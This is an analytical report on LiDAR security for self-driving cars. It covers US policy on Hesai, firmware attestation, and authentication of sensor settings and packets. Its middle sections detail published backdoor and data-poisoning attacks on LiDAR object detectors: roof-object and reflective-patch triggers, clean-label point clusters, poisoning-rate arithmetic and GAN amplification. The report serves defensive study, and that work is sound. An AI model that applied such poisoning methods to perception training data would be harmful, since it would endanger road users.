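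It matters which companies these are, because some carmakers have a financial interest in the answer. Chinese companies have helped cut the price of a LiDAR from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred. RJ Scaringe, the chief executive of the American carmaker Rivian, has said that at this price "all the real choices are coming out of China". Rivian has considered making LiDARs in the United States with Chinese technology. This might reduce the risk of tampering in the factory, but not the risk from firmware that engineers in China still wrote and updated.

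### American restrictions at the start of December 2026

The Pentagon publishes an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. It first listed Hesai in January 2024. In October 2024 it withdrew that listing and immediately relisted the company on broader grounds, and it renewed the listing in June 2026. *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites reports that link Hesai to the Chinese military through a state-owned electronics group. Hesai denies this. CSIS warns that such links can be unclear and that conjecture can raise tensions without improving security.

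Hesai sued, and on 18 August 2026 it won an appeal on procedural grounds. The D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. The judges left the 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon corrects this, and did not rule on whether the evidence of Hesai's alleged military ties justified it. The case did not concern the security of the sensors.

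The listing bars the Pentagon from contracting with Hesai and restricts contracts and funding from the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. Separately, Section 164 of the defence act for 2025 prohibits the Defense Department from buying or using LiDAR from certain countries, including China, according to a Senate press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. Section 164 took effect on 30 June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Section 164 Is Here* (2026).

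Private companies have more freedom. The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company* reported in July 2026 that Hesai's sensors were still in American robotaxis and trucks, and that the Pentagon's listing did nothing to stop this. The Commerce Department has restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. Its original 2024 proposal covered communications systems and automated-driving software, but FDD complained at the time that it did not explicitly include LiDAR.

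Congress is considering several stricter measures:

- The SAFE LiDAR Act would phase out LiDAR linked to China and other countries the United States regards as adversaries. LegiScan's *SAFE LiDAR Act* (2025) records its introduction in the House on 10 December 2025 and its referral to three committees.
- The Securing Infrastructure from Adversaries Act would stop the Transportation Department from giving contracts, grants or loans to organisations that use LiDAR from listed companies, as Senator Baldwin's office's *Baldwin, Budd Lead Bipartisan Bill* explains. Its sponsors introduced it in the Senate on 5 March 2026.
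- A broader bill would ban Chinese vehicles and some vehicle technology. A Senate committee approved a version in July 2026, though Li (2026), in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, reported that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted substantial changes. In early December, sponsors from both chambers announced an agreement, and Ya Libnan's *U.S. Congress set to vote on shutting Chinese automakers out* (2026) reported that the House would vote in the week of 7 December. Whether a ban on Chinese "automotive technology" would apply to a LiDAR in an American car depends on how the final text defines the term.

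The stated reasons for these bills concern espionage more than false measurements. Nextgov's *New bill seeks ‘phase-out’ of LiDAR tech tied to foreign adversaries* (2025) quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, promoting the SAFE LiDAR Act, as warning of "a silent gateway into America's infrastructure". Banning Chinese sensors would reduce the Chinese government's influence over what is in American cars, but it would not protect an American or European sensor against a compromised component supplier, a stolen signing key or a dishonest technician.

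### Secure boot, attestation and firmware audits

Hallyburton and Pajic would begin by protecting the sensor's own program, whoever made the sensor. In secure boot, a small program in permanent memory starts first and checks the next program's signature before running it. Each program then checks the one after it until the full firmware is running. If a signature is wrong, the sensor does not start. The first program and the key it uses must be in hardware that updates cannot change, known as a root of trust. The sensor should also reject versions older than its current one, since an old version may be correctly signed but contain a known weakness.

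Secure boot takes place inside the sensor, so the car's computer doesn't learn the result. Attestation provides the computer with evidence. It sends the sensor a random number n, and a protected part of the sensor returns the signature

σ = Sign(n, H(firmware), H(settings))

where H is a cryptographic hash. The computer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions. Because n is different each time, malicious code can't reuse an answer recorded before it arrived. The signing key has to be out of the firmware's reach, or the malicious code could sign the hashes of a clean version. Including the settings closes a gap that firmware signing usually leaves open, provided that the computer has the correct hash for each sensor's own calibration.

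Neither secure boot nor attestation can identify malicious code in an approved version, so finding it requires somebody independent of the manufacturer to examine the firmware. An auditor who reads the source code also needs to compile it and confirm that the result has the same hash as the firmware in the sensors. Otherwise, the manufacturer could show the auditor one program and install another. If the hashes match, attestation can later confirm that a particular sensor is running the version the auditor examined. Each update requires a new review, at least of the parts that have changed.

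| Attack | Secure boot | Attestation | Firmware audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved firmware installed after sale | Blocks it | Reveals it | No effect |
| Malicious code added before signing | No effect | No effect | May find it |
| Code inserted into memory while the sensor is running | No effect | Reveals it only if the check covers running memory | May find the weakness that allowed it |
| Altered settings or calibration | Blocks them only if the signature covers them | Reveals them if the check includes them | No effect |
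| Malicious circuit in a chip | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless experts also examine the chip |

Each of these measures has a drawback. Manufacturers regard their signal processing as a trade secret and may not want outsiders to read it. Hesai has accepted some outside scrutiny. Youd (2026) reported in *Hesai Joins Nvidia Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* that the lab's rules would require the company to evaluate its LiDARs for cybersecurity. The evaluation would help against malicious code only if the inspectors can read the firmware and confirm that the sensors customers receive run the same version.

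Attestation takes time on the sensor's small processor, and Hallyburton and Pajic warn that it could add delays and new points of failure. They point to published designs, including one for devices with strict timing requirements, but did not try any on a LiDAR. Attestation is not yet standard for car sensors. A carmaker would also have to decide what the car does if a check fails. The car can stay parked if this happens before a drive, but an immediate stop at speed could be dangerous, and an attacker who could disrupt the check would have a new way to cause one. Treating the LiDAR as faulty and slowing down using the other sensors seems safer.

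Buying sensors from more than one manufacturer would make it less likely that the same malicious code affected all of them, although the car would then have to compare their data and decide which to trust. Keeping attestation results would also help developers who use cars to collect training data. If someone discovers malicious code in a firmware version years later, the developers could use a record of which version each sensor was running to find the affected recordings without discarding the entire archive.

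## Altered datasets and what they teach a model

A false recording harms later cars only if a model learns something from it. An attacker can also alter the dataset directly. In nearly all experiments on LiDAR models, researchers do this themselves by editing the training files, then train a detector and count its mistakes. The results are good evidence of how altered data can change what a model learns, but weaker evidence that an attacker could get such data into a company's training set.

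### Routes into the training set

Falsified recordings can come from a developer's own cars or from its customers' cars. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) say in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that developers commonly collect point clouds from users of self-driving cars, who usually draw the boxes around objects themselves. A dishonest user could then supply a false recording with a matching label. Parsons and Li (2026) consider this unrealistic in *MIRAGE*, arguing that companies that label their own data control the process tightly and that companies that use outside labels review them. Neither paper gives figures on how common each arrangement is. The 2026 survey of attacks in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes another possibility, that someone intercepts the data during collection.

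An attacker can also change the recordings once they are in storage. In October 2026, the University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car* presented a study of 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024. Researchers there and at Chalmers University of Technology compared them with those from the previous decade and found a shift from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it. McRae's *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (2026) reports that more than a third of the flaws came from external apps, websites and cloud services. Evertiq's *Forskare varnar* (2026) reports that the researchers also warn of manipulated AI.

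The shift of security risks to apps and cloud services matters for training data because recordings also end up on remote servers. But Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, cautions that reported flaws are not a count of hacked cars. Nor do they show how many training archives are exposed. A flaw that lets someone read customers' data may not let them change anything, and poisoning requires write access. Public lists can also miss the relevant mistakes. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) drew on the US National Vulnerability Database, which mainly records flaws in products. A storage account that one company left open by mistake would usually not appear there.

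A modified public dataset could affect many developers. An attacker might submit altered scenes to a dataset that accepts outside contributions, or publish a changed copy of a well-known dataset. Checking the download against the original publisher's hash would reveal a changed copy, but not poisoned scenes that were already in the original.

For models that predict movement or choose driving actions, the label is often what happened next in the recording. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an attacker can poison the relationship between an input and its future, and that checking each separately is not enough. False sensor data could create a harmful pair without any change to the label. Suppose the LiDAR on a human-driven data-collection car reports a pedestrian on an empty road. The driver sees nobody and keeps going. The recording now pairs a pedestrian in the point cloud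 with a decision not to brake, even though the label accurately records what the driver did.

### Poisoning as a mixture

Suppose a training set contains N examples and an attacker alters a share p of them, so that pN are poisoned. The developer then trains the model on the mixture. If θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, training tries to minimise

L(θ) = (1 − p) L_clean(θ) + p L_poison(θ)

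where L_clean and L_poison are the model's average errors on the clean and the altered examples, each measured against the labels in the dataset. The training program cannot tell the two groups apart. If an altered label is wrong, the model reduces its measured error by reproducing the mistake.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* gives a similar definition with two extra conditions. The attacker can alter only a limited number of examples, and the altered dataset must stay close enough to the original to pass statistical checks.

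It may seem surprising that a backdoor can work when p is very small. The reason is that the poisoned examples have little competition. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger on cars and deletes their labels, and a share c of the clean examples happens to contain a similar object on a correctly labelled car. Of all the examples that show such an object, the share that carries the attacker's message is

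p / [p + (1 − p)c]

With p at 0.5% and c at 0.1%, the trigger is rare in the training data, but 83% of the examples that contain it carry the attacker's label. If c is 5%, perhaps because the trigger looks like an ordinary roof box, that share falls to 9%. An unusual trigger therefore needs fewer poisoned examples, though it may also look more suspicious to anyone who inspects the data.

The poisoning rate is not the same as the share of data that an attacker controls. Consider a company that collects data with 200 cars, each recording the same amount. If one has a compromised sensor, that car supplies 1/200, or 0.5%, of the frames. They count as poison for a particular attack only if they survive selection and carry the pattern and label that the attack needs. As a rough estimate,

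p = f × a × k × m

where f is the car's share of the recordings, a is the fraction of its frames that contain the pattern, k is how much more often than average the developer selects those frames, and m is the fraction that end up with the needed label. If the pattern appears in a tenth of the car's frames, selection treats them like any others and half get the right label, then

p = 0.5% × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025%

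or one frame in 4,000. If the selection software prefers unusual scenes and picks the falsified ones ten times as often, the rate rises to 0.25%. Strict selection could also reduce it to zero.

Another reason the rates in different studies are hard to compare is that an altered frame may contain one trigger or several. Small datasets also make a low percentage look more impressive than it may be. In KITTI, 0.5% of the training frames is only about 16, while in a set of a million frames it is 5,000. None of the LiDAR studies discussed here tests whether success depends on the percentage or the number of altered frames.

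### Wrong labels without access to the labels

An attacker who can edit labels can delete a car's bounding box, resize it or change its class. This makes poisoning much easier, because the attacker can put the intended mistake directly into the labels the model learns from. It also leaves evidence, since anyone who looks at the scene can easily spot a car with no box.

Automatic labelling could give similar influence to an attacker who controls only the sensor. Many developers need boxes around objects in camera images, and they can get them by detecting the objects in LiDAR data and transferring the boxes to the image. If a compromised LiDAR removes a car from the point cloud, the labelling model draws no box around it. The image still shows the car, so a model trained on that image learns to treat the car as background.

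Removing the car does less damage to a model that uses only LiDAR. The point cloud and the labels both show an empty road, so the example doesn't teach the model to ignore anything in its input. The greatest danger is therefore to models that learn from one sensor using labels made from another. To create a backdoor, the attacker would also have to remove only cars that carry a particular visible mark. Otherwise the camera model would become worse at finding cars in general, which ordinary tests would probably reveal.

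Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a driving model through labels generated from LiDAR. The mechanism is inferred from how such labelling works, but an attack's success would depend on how often a second model or a person checks the boxes against the image.

### An object on the roof

Zhang and colleagues describe their 2022 study as the first on backdoors in LiDAR object detection. They aimed for a detector that works normally but misses any car with a particular object on its roof. The attacker in the study cannot see the developer's clean data, but knows the detector's design and trains a copy of it. The attacker uses the copy to find where on the roof the object most changes the features the detector extracts from the car. The attacker then adds the object's points to cars in some training scenes and deletes the boxes that label those cars.

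The team mixed such scenes with 3,187 clean ones from KITTI and trained PIXOR, a detector that divides the point cloud into a grid. They defined attack success as the percentage of object-carrying cars that the detector missed. With a ball of 40 cm radius and a poisoning rate of 14%, success was 92%, compared with 74% when they placed the ball at random on the roof. Recall on clean scenes fell by 7 percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 2%, success was still above 50%. At 14%, the same attack reached 83% on PointPillars, a detector that divides the scene into vertical columns, but only 63% on VoxelNet, which divides it into small boxes.

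For the physical tests, the team again trained a detector on simulated objects. They then put real objects on a Honda saloon and drove towards it with an Ouster LiDAR, from 30 m away to 5 m. The detector missed the car in 96% of 187 sweeps with a cargo bag on the roof, and in 97% of 130 sweeps with an exercise ball. When the Honda was moving, the success rate with the bag was 95%. The trigger didn't have to be placed exactly, since shifting the bag by 10 cm lowered the success rate only to 92%.

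Replacing the cargo bag with a cardboard box or a suitcase still hid the car from the model 76% of the time. This makes the attack easier to carry out but harder to keep secret, because ordinary roof luggage could trigger the fault by accident. A developer might notice this if the test set included enough cars with loaded roofs.

The paper compares the poisoned detector with a clean one only on cars without the object. It doesn't report how often a clean detector would miss the Honda with a bag on its roof, so the bag itself may have caused some of the misses. It probably didn't cause most of them, since the attack's success in the KITTI tests rose considerably with the poisoning rate.

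Missing boxes on obvious cars would be easy to spot, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a stealthier version. They created clusters of points that produce car-like features inside the detector but don't look like cars to people. They attached the trigger to these clusters and hid them in parts of the scene with a similar density of points. They gave the clusters no boxes and left the boxes on every real car in place. When 50 people looked for vehicles in these scenes, they recognised the fake ones in 13.5% of observations. The attack succeeded on 75% of the test cars in KITTI, and on 94% of sweeps with the cargo bag on the real car.

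This version may not need access to the labels, because an annotator who overlooks a cluster will leave it without a box, as the attacker wants. An automatic labelling model could defeat the attack, since it would probably respond to the same car-like features as the detector and put a box around the cluster. The detector would then learn to associate the trigger with a car. Automatic labelling might therefore be safer than human labelling in this case, though the team did not test this.

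### A reflective patch

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) used a small painted plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign on a car's rear window, which is less conspicuous than a large ball on the roof. The plate stands out in the point cloud because glass returns little light to a LiDAR. LiDARs also record intensity, the strength of each return, which depends on the material, distance and angle. The team's main idea was to choose a material with a reliable return and simulate its intensity correctly in the training data.

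They scored each material M with the formula

score(M) = 0.2 × R_specular + 0.8 × R_diffuse

Specular reflection is mirror-like and returns strongly only when the surface faces the sensor. Diffuse reflection scatters light in many directions, so some of it returns from almost any angle. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, scored highest. To simulate the plate, the team averaged its reflectance over possible angles and reduced the number of points with distance, as happens with a real object.

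The researchers trained the detectors on KITTI's 3,712 training frames after altering 15% of them. In most tests, the altered labels gave a car with the plate a much smaller box. The researchers then tested the detectors on about 500 real recordings with physical triggers at various distances and angles. Success for this version of the attack means the proportion by which the detected box shrank, not the share of cars that the detector missed. It was 94% for VoxelNet and SECOND, 90% for PointPillars, and 96% for MVXNet, which also uses a camera.

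When the team instead deleted the boxes in training, the attack made 95% of boxes disappear for VoxelNet but only 58% for MVXNet. The attacker had left the camera images unchanged, which probably helped MVXNet, the fusion model, keep detecting some of the cars. The camera did not prevent boxes from shrinking, so its benefit depended on the attacker's goal.

The shrinkage depended heavily on the poisoning rate. At 5%, it was 70% for VoxelNet and 65% for MVXNet. That rate amounts to about 186 frames in KITTI, and a comparable share of a large company's data would be very difficult to alter through a few compromised cars.

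The real recordings make this stronger evidence than a purely digital test, but some of the explanation is doubtful. The formula ranks aluminium slightly above copper and puts paper last. In the physical tests, copper reached 78% and aluminium only 37%, while paper copies of the signs reached 46% to 51%. The formula predicted the best material but not the order of the others. Simulating the intensity accurately seems to help. On MVXNet, the full simulation reached 96%, compared with 92% for random intensities and 80% for a fixed value.

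Chaturvedi and colleagues also report that their method was far more effective than the 2022 method, which reached only 34% to 43% in the same tests. For this comparison, they replaced the 2022 method's large roof object with their own small sign. The 2022 method was built around bulky objects and may be unsuited to a thin sign. In its own road tests, it hid the Honda in 96% of sweeps.

The paper reports a mean average precision of about 90% on clean data but gives no figure for detectors trained without poisoned data. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how much the attack reduced normal performance or whether a developer would have noticed the drop.

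### Correct labels

A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, unlike the roof and window attacks, which change labels or rely on annotators to overlook something. The attacker adds the trigger only to objects that already belong to the target class, such as cars. If the model learns to associate the trigger with cars, it may later report a car when the trigger appears on a pedestrian.

Parsons and Li tested this idea on KITTI in June 2026. They used a separate detector, trained on clean data, to shape a cluster of 250 points that would make it report a car. They made four slightly varied copies of the cluster and placed the resulting 1,000 points on one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 training frames, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They then trained PointPillars further on the altered set and put the cluster on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists.

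The main result is a misclassification rate of 73%, the share of cases where the detector no longer found the pedestrian or cyclist but reported a car within 3 m, with a confidence of at least 0.1. For comparison, the team trained another copy of PointPillars with a random cluster of the same size and number of points.

| Result on PointPillars | Optimised cluster | Random cluster |
|---|---|---|
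| Pedestrian reported as a car | 63% | 29% |
| Pedestrian missed, no car reported | 37% | 71% |
| Cyclist reported as a car | 83% | 55% |
| Cyclist missed, no car reported | 15% | 45% |

Shaping the cluster makes the detector more likely to report a car, but hiding the person doesn't depend on the shape. Even with the random cluster, PointPillars missed every pedestrian and cyclist.

It is much less clear how much of this comes from poisoning. Parsons and Li don't report how an unpoisoned PointPillars responds to the same cluster. A thousand extra points on a pedestrian might confuse any detector, and the team had shaped the cluster to make an unpoisoned detector report a car. The share of people who went undetected also changed little across poisoning rates from 0.1% (three frames) to 15%. The rate of false cars did rise with the amount of poison, so training probably had some effect. But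 without the unpoisoned model's results, the 73% doesn't measure what the 16 frames taught the model.

It is also uncertain how much the poisoning reduces normal performance. Mean average precision on clean data fell by 6.1 points to 57.5, and by 7.7 points with the random cluster. Parsons and Li attribute almost all of the loss to the extra round of training because it occurred in both versions. But both versions were trained on poisoned data. Training a third copy for equally long on clean data would have separated the two causes. A drop of 6 points might also prompt a developer to investigate.

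The attack was weaker on SECOND, which divides space into small boxes and takes more account of an object's vertical structure. Even with a poisoning rate of 10%, more points and looser criteria, the optimised cluster's misclassification rate was 47.5%, below the random cluster's 56.5%. When the team counted only cars reported with a confidence of at least 0.5, the rate was 25.5% for the optimised cluster and 8% for the random one. The optimised cluster therefore caused fewer misclassifications overall but more high-confidence ones. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

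Parsons and Li propose a trigger made of small reflectors that someone could wear like a backpack, but nobody has built it yet. They tested it only by inserting points into files, and they inserted the same number at every distance, whereas a real object returns fewer points the farther away it is. When Chaturvedi and colleagues trained VoxelNet without adjusting their own trigger for distance, the trigger's success rate on real recordings fell from 94% to 80%. The backpack's success rate might fall as much or more, because its effect seems to depend on a dense cluster of points.

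Most earlier LiDAR backdoors required changes to the labels. Parsons and Li identify one exception, BadMDA, which involves cars that share perception data and an attacker with inside access to part of the model. Requiring only extra points would be an important reduction in what an attacker needs, if a test against an unpoisoned detector confirms that the backdoor works.

### Training data made by another model

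Developers often enlarge a dataset through augmentation, adding varied copies of existing examples or generating new ones. This could dilute poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues suggest augmentation as a possible reason VoxelNet resisted their attack better than PointPillars. But if the model that generates new examples has learned from poisoned data, its output may spread the damage.

In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One generates examples, and the other tries to distinguish them from the training data. As the generating network improves, its output looks more like the training data, including any faults that are common there.

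The team trained a classifier to tell apart two classes from ModelNet, a collection of computer-aided design (CAD) shapes, using 1,500 training objects and 300 test objects from each class. To poison the data, they removed half the points at random from some objects in the target class and left the labels correct. They wanted to make the classifier worse at recognising the whole class, so they used no trigger. They trained the classifier once on the original objects and once with target-class examples generated by the GAN, which had learned from the poisoned set. Both training sets were the same size, and the test objects were always clean.

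Their attack success rate is the number of additional misses caused by poisoning, as a percentage of all test objects:

ASR = 100 × (misses after poisoning − misses before) / 600

Only the 300 objects in the target class can count as misses, so the measure cannot exceed 50%. A success rate of 17.6% means about 106 extra misses, or 35% of the target class.

| Poisoning rate | Success without generated data | Extra misses among 300 | Success with generated data | Extra misses among 300 |
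|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | about 7 | 6.4% | about 38 |
| 20% | 2.8% | about 17 | 12.0% | about 72 |
| 40% | 5.8% | about 35 | 17.6% | about 106 |

The GAN made the damage about three times as large at a 40% rate and five times as large at 10%. Lazrag and colleagues suggest that the GAN reinforced features shared by clean and altered objects. They repeated each experiment five times and found little variation, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

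The experimental conditions were still very different from driving. CAD shapes are complete, isolated objects, while a LiDAR captures only the near side of a car in a crowded scene. The classifier chose between two classes and did not have to locate objects. The team tested only one kind of damage and one generator, and a newer generator might reproduce the fault better or worse. A few compromised cars could not supply anywhere near a 40% rate, although the effect was already visible at 10%.

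Lazrag and colleagues also estimate that the effect on a car's decision-making at the highest poisoning rate is 4% without generated data and 13% with it. These figures come from a diagram of how the car's functions depend on one another. The team set the strengths of the links using expert judgement, so the estimate is an illustration, not a measurement of driving.

A company that generates training scenes should check the data used to train its generator, because the generated scenes have no capture history that could expose a fault in that data. The scenes may also blend many recordings, which makes it hard to remove the influence of one bad source afterwards.

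### What each attacker could supply

The experiments assume that somebody can edit a dataset freely. Attackers elsewhere on the data path have less freedom.

| Change to the training data | Attacker who could make it |
|---|---|
| Add an object or patch to cars and alter their boxes | Someone with access to stored recordings and labels, or a user who supplies both |
| Add unlabelled, car-like clusters | Someone with access to recordings; possibly code in a sensor, if annotators overlook the clusters |
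| Add a cluster to correctly labelled cars | Someone with access to recordings; possibly code in a sensor or an attacker on the car's network |
| Remove half the points from many objects | Someone with access to stored recordings; code in the sensors of many cars |

An attacker who can edit the archive has the simplest task, because they can choose the scenes, change the points and labels together, and check the result before anyone trains on it. A labelling contractor may be able to change only the bounding boxes, which is enough to make a model worse. To plant a backdoor, the contractor would have to find an unusual object that already appears on some cars in the recordings and mislabel those cars.

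Code inside a sensor can alter every recording the sensor makes, but like an attacker on the network, it is limited to one or two distances per beam. It can't add 1,000 points to a finished point cloud, as Parsons and Li did. An attacker using either method would also need to recognise suitable cars while the vehicle is moving, and normally can't see which frames the developer selects.

A roadside laser is poorly suited to planting a precise trigger because it can't draw a chosen shape on most newer LiDARs. Removing points is easier, but an attacker would have to reach a large part of the fleet to match the poisoning rates in the augmentation study.

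Placing real objects in the street may be more practical than any of these sensor attacks. If someone parks a car with a strange object on its roof beside a road that data-collection vehicles use, the recordings are accurate, authentic and unaltered, so no check on the sensor would find anything wrong. Parsons and Li have this kind of attacker in mind, although in their experiment they edited the files and chose the frames themselves.

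The number of recordings needed is a serious obstacle. A vehicle at 30 km/h with the parked car in view for 60 m records it for about 7 seconds. If the developer labels two frames a second, one pass provides about 14 frames. Reaching 0.5% of a million-frame dataset would take around 350 passes, assuming the developer keeps every frame. A developer that removes near-identical scenes would keep far fewer frames, but a small dataset from a single neighbourhood would be much easier to influence.

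No published LiDAR experiment appears to follow false data from capture to a trained driving model. Zhang and colleagues and Chaturvedi and colleagues put simulated objects in the training data and used real ones only after training. Parsons and Li cite two camera studies, on traffic lights and lane markings, that demonstrated physical backdoors and may come closer. The LiDAR experiments leave out the stage in which a developer's selection and labelling either preserve the false data or filter them out. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that an attack through a sensor has to survive capture and preprocessing, which an edit to a finished file avoids.

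Researchers could run the experiment with existing equipment. Hallyburton and Pajic already had a modified LiDAR that could add false people to its data, and a detector trained on scenes from the same model of sensor. Researchers could record some of the training scenes with the malicious code active, label them in the usual way and retrain the detector. This would show how much of the false data reaches the detector and what the detector learns from it.

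## Securing sensor settings and authenticating the data stream

Much of the possible tampering between a sensor and the recorder relies on an open settings page or a receiver that accepts packets from anyone. Engineers can fix both weaknesses, often with features the sensor already has.

### Locking down the settings

The order of the steps matters because a new password or key gives little protection if an attacker is listening when an engineer sets it. The security chapter of Hesai's 2023 manual for the Pandar128E3X shows what the steps involve on a real sensor.

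1. Separate the sensor's network from the rest of the car. The simplest way is a cable straight to the driving computer. The usual alternative is a virtual network (VLAN), in which a switch keeps groups of devices apart. Either one stops a compromised entertainment system from reaching the LiDAR. Hesai's VLAN setting is off by default, and turning it on cuts the sensor's connection to the network clock. Assigning the sensor's port to a VLAN in the switch should avoid this.
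2. Restrict who may send and receive. The switch should accept LiDAR data only from the socket the sensor is plugged into, and limit how much other devices can send. This stops forged packets and floods from elsewhere on the network. A rule based only on the sender's easily copied address would be weak.
3. Close the management interface or require a login. This stops an intruder from blanking out part of the scene or putting the sensor on standby. Hesai's master security switch is off by default. Turning it on forces users to log in, but the manual prints the default password, so engineers also have to change it.
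4. Encrypt management connections. This stops someone on the network from reading the password or altering commands on their way to the sensor. In Hesai's basic encrypted mode, only the user's computer verifies who is at the other end. Hesai recommends the two-way mode, in which the sensor also checks the computer's certificate. That mode appears to cover only the command interface, so the web page still relies on the password.
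5. Fix the data destination. Hesai's sensors broadcast to every device by default, but an engineer can enter a single receiver's address. Other devices then normally can't record the point cloud. This makes it harder to tailor false packets to the scene, as Hallyburton and colleagues' simulated attacker did.
6. Accept only signed firmware. This stops an intruder from installing an unapproved program, though not malicious code that someone added before signing. Hesai's upgrade files are always encrypted and signed, whatever the position of the master switch.
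7. Log changes. A log doesn't prevent tampering, but it can show when a setting changed and therefore which recordings are suspect.
8. Compare the settings with an approved copy before each recording. This catches changes that somebody made in the workshop or on an earlier drive.

The last step is fairly easy on the Pandar128E3X. An engineer can download a single file containing every adjustable setting, the firmware versions and the upgrade history. A script can compare it with the approved copy in seconds, ignoring values that naturally vary. The comparison should include settings that look harmless, because some of them change which measurements are recorded. Hesai's optional filters, for example, delete scattered points and points at the edges of objects.

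A check before the drive can't detect a change during it, but some settings also appear in every packet. In the format described in Hesai's *OT128 128-Channel Mechanical Lidar User Manual* (2026), these include the motor speed, the resolution mode and the choice of returns. The format has no field for the permitted range of angles, so it is still worth comparing the settings again after the drive.

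The OT128 also keeps logs of operations, upgrades and faults, and counts the commands it has executed since it last started. A restart would presumably reset that count, but it also adds one to the sensor's total start-up count. Engineers should copy the logs to another computer, where an intruder in the sensor can't erase them. Malicious firmware could still report the approved settings while using different ones, which is a reason to use attestation as well.

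Developers can more easily avoid loose settings on data-collection cars if those cars carry the same sensors as production cars, because both could then use the same approved configuration. The Robot Report's *Ouster releases REV8 OS sensor family with native-color lidar* (2026) cites Ouster's statement that its new sensors are affordable enough for customers to use the same set on both kinds of car.

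### Hesai's packet signature has a separate control

The "point cloud signature" in Hesai's packets is a message authentication code (MAC) computed with HMAC-SHA256, a standard method that combines a secret key with a hash. It adds 32 bytes to an 861-byte packet.

The signature is off by default, and the master security switch doesn't turn it on. A developer could turn on the switch, change the password and still record packets without tags. An engineer can also enter the secret key with the master switch off, but the key then crosses the network unencrypted, which Hesai advises against. The manual also prints a default key. If nobody changes it, someone who eavesdrops on the start of a session could probably compute valid tags.

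Hesai asks customers to restore the default password before returning a loaned or faulty unit. A team that fits a borrowed LiDAR as a replacement between drives should therefore assume that it has the default password.

Hesai's newer manuals give less detail. The OT128 manual refers readers to a separate Security Manual, available on request, for security functions. The only value the OT128 manual lists for the digital signature marker is 0, so the packets it describes are apparently unsigned. Hesai's *AT128P 128-Channel Hybrid Solid-State Lidar User Manual* (2026) includes a 32-byte cybersecurity field, the same length as the older signature, but labels it only "Reserved". The Security Manual may explain how to sign packets on both models. Withholding the method makes it harder for buyers to compare sensors and adds little protection, because a MAC's strength comes from its secret key. Both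 models still broadcast by default.

### How a receiver recognises a genuine packet

Authentication starts with a secret key K shared by the sensor and the driving computer. The manufacturer can install the key in the factory, or a workshop can install it when fitting the sensor. Each sensor and computer pair should have its own key. If a whole fleet used the same one, anyone who extracted it from a scrapped sensor could forge packets for every car.

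Each time the sensor starts, the two devices exchange random numbers n₁ and n₂ and compute a session key:

S = KDF(K, n₁, n₂)

The key derivation function (KDF) mixes its inputs so thoroughly that someone who learns S can't recover K. A packet from yesterday's drive fails today's check because the random numbers have changed.

The sensor then numbers its packets. For packet number i with contents d, it computes

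tag = MAC(S, i ‖ d)

where ‖ means that the sensor joins the two pieces of data. It sends the number, the contents and the tag. Hesai's packet number has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. A LiDAR that sends a packet every 0.1° and turns ten times a second would use them all in

2³² / 36,000 ≈ 119,000 s

which is 33 hours. The devices need a new session key before the numbers start again, or an old packet could pass as a new one.

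The receiver computes the tag for itself and compares it with the one in the packet. If they match, it checks that the packet number is higher than the last one it accepted. Gaps in the numbering are acceptable because UDP sometimes loses packets. The receiver must check the tag before it updates its record of the latest number. Otherwise, a forged packet with a very high number would make it reject the genuine packets that follow.

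A counter lets the receiver detect repeated packets but not delayed ones, because delayed packets still have valid tags and numbers if they arrive in the right order. To detect a delay, the receiver has to compare each packet's timestamp with a clock that the attacker hasn't shifted.

The car also needs a rule for failed checks. Ethernet hardware discards most frames damaged in transit, so a bad tag usually means a forgery or a setup error. But braking for one bad tag would be unwise, because an attacker could then stop the car with a single packet. The receiver can discard the packet and continue as long as genuine ones keep arriving. If large parts of the scene are missing for several sweeps, the car should respond as it would to a failed attestation check, by slowing down and relying on its other sensors. The recorder can keep rejected packets in a separate file so that they are available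 to investigators but not used for training.

### MACsec, SecOC, packet signatures and camera security

Four methods can protect sensor data inside a car. They differ mainly in which device adds the tag and which removes it.

Media Access Control Security (MACsec) protects individual Ethernet frames between neighbouring devices. Here, "MAC" refers to network hardware, not message authentication codes. *Automotive MACsec Introduction* (Lapczynski, 2025) explains that MACsec operates in switches, Ethernet controllers and the chips that drive the cable, while a companion protocol called MKA arranges the keys. Each frame gets a packet number and a tag, and MACsec can also encrypt the contents. If a device spliced into the cable alters a frame, the receiver can detect the change. But each switch checks and removes the protection before adding new protection for the next cable, so a compromised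 switch can still change the data.

The extra data is modest. One of Ouster's 12,608-byte packets needs nine standard Ethernet frames, and MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each:

9 × 32 / 12,608 ≈ 2.3%

MACsec adds about 3 megabits a second to the 129-megabit-per-second stream, or about 2%. A single 32-byte tag for the whole packet would add only 0.25%. Hesai's 861-byte packets each fit in one frame, so either method adds 3.7%. Speed shouldn't be a problem for MACsec, because the network chips do the calculations as fast as the data arrives.

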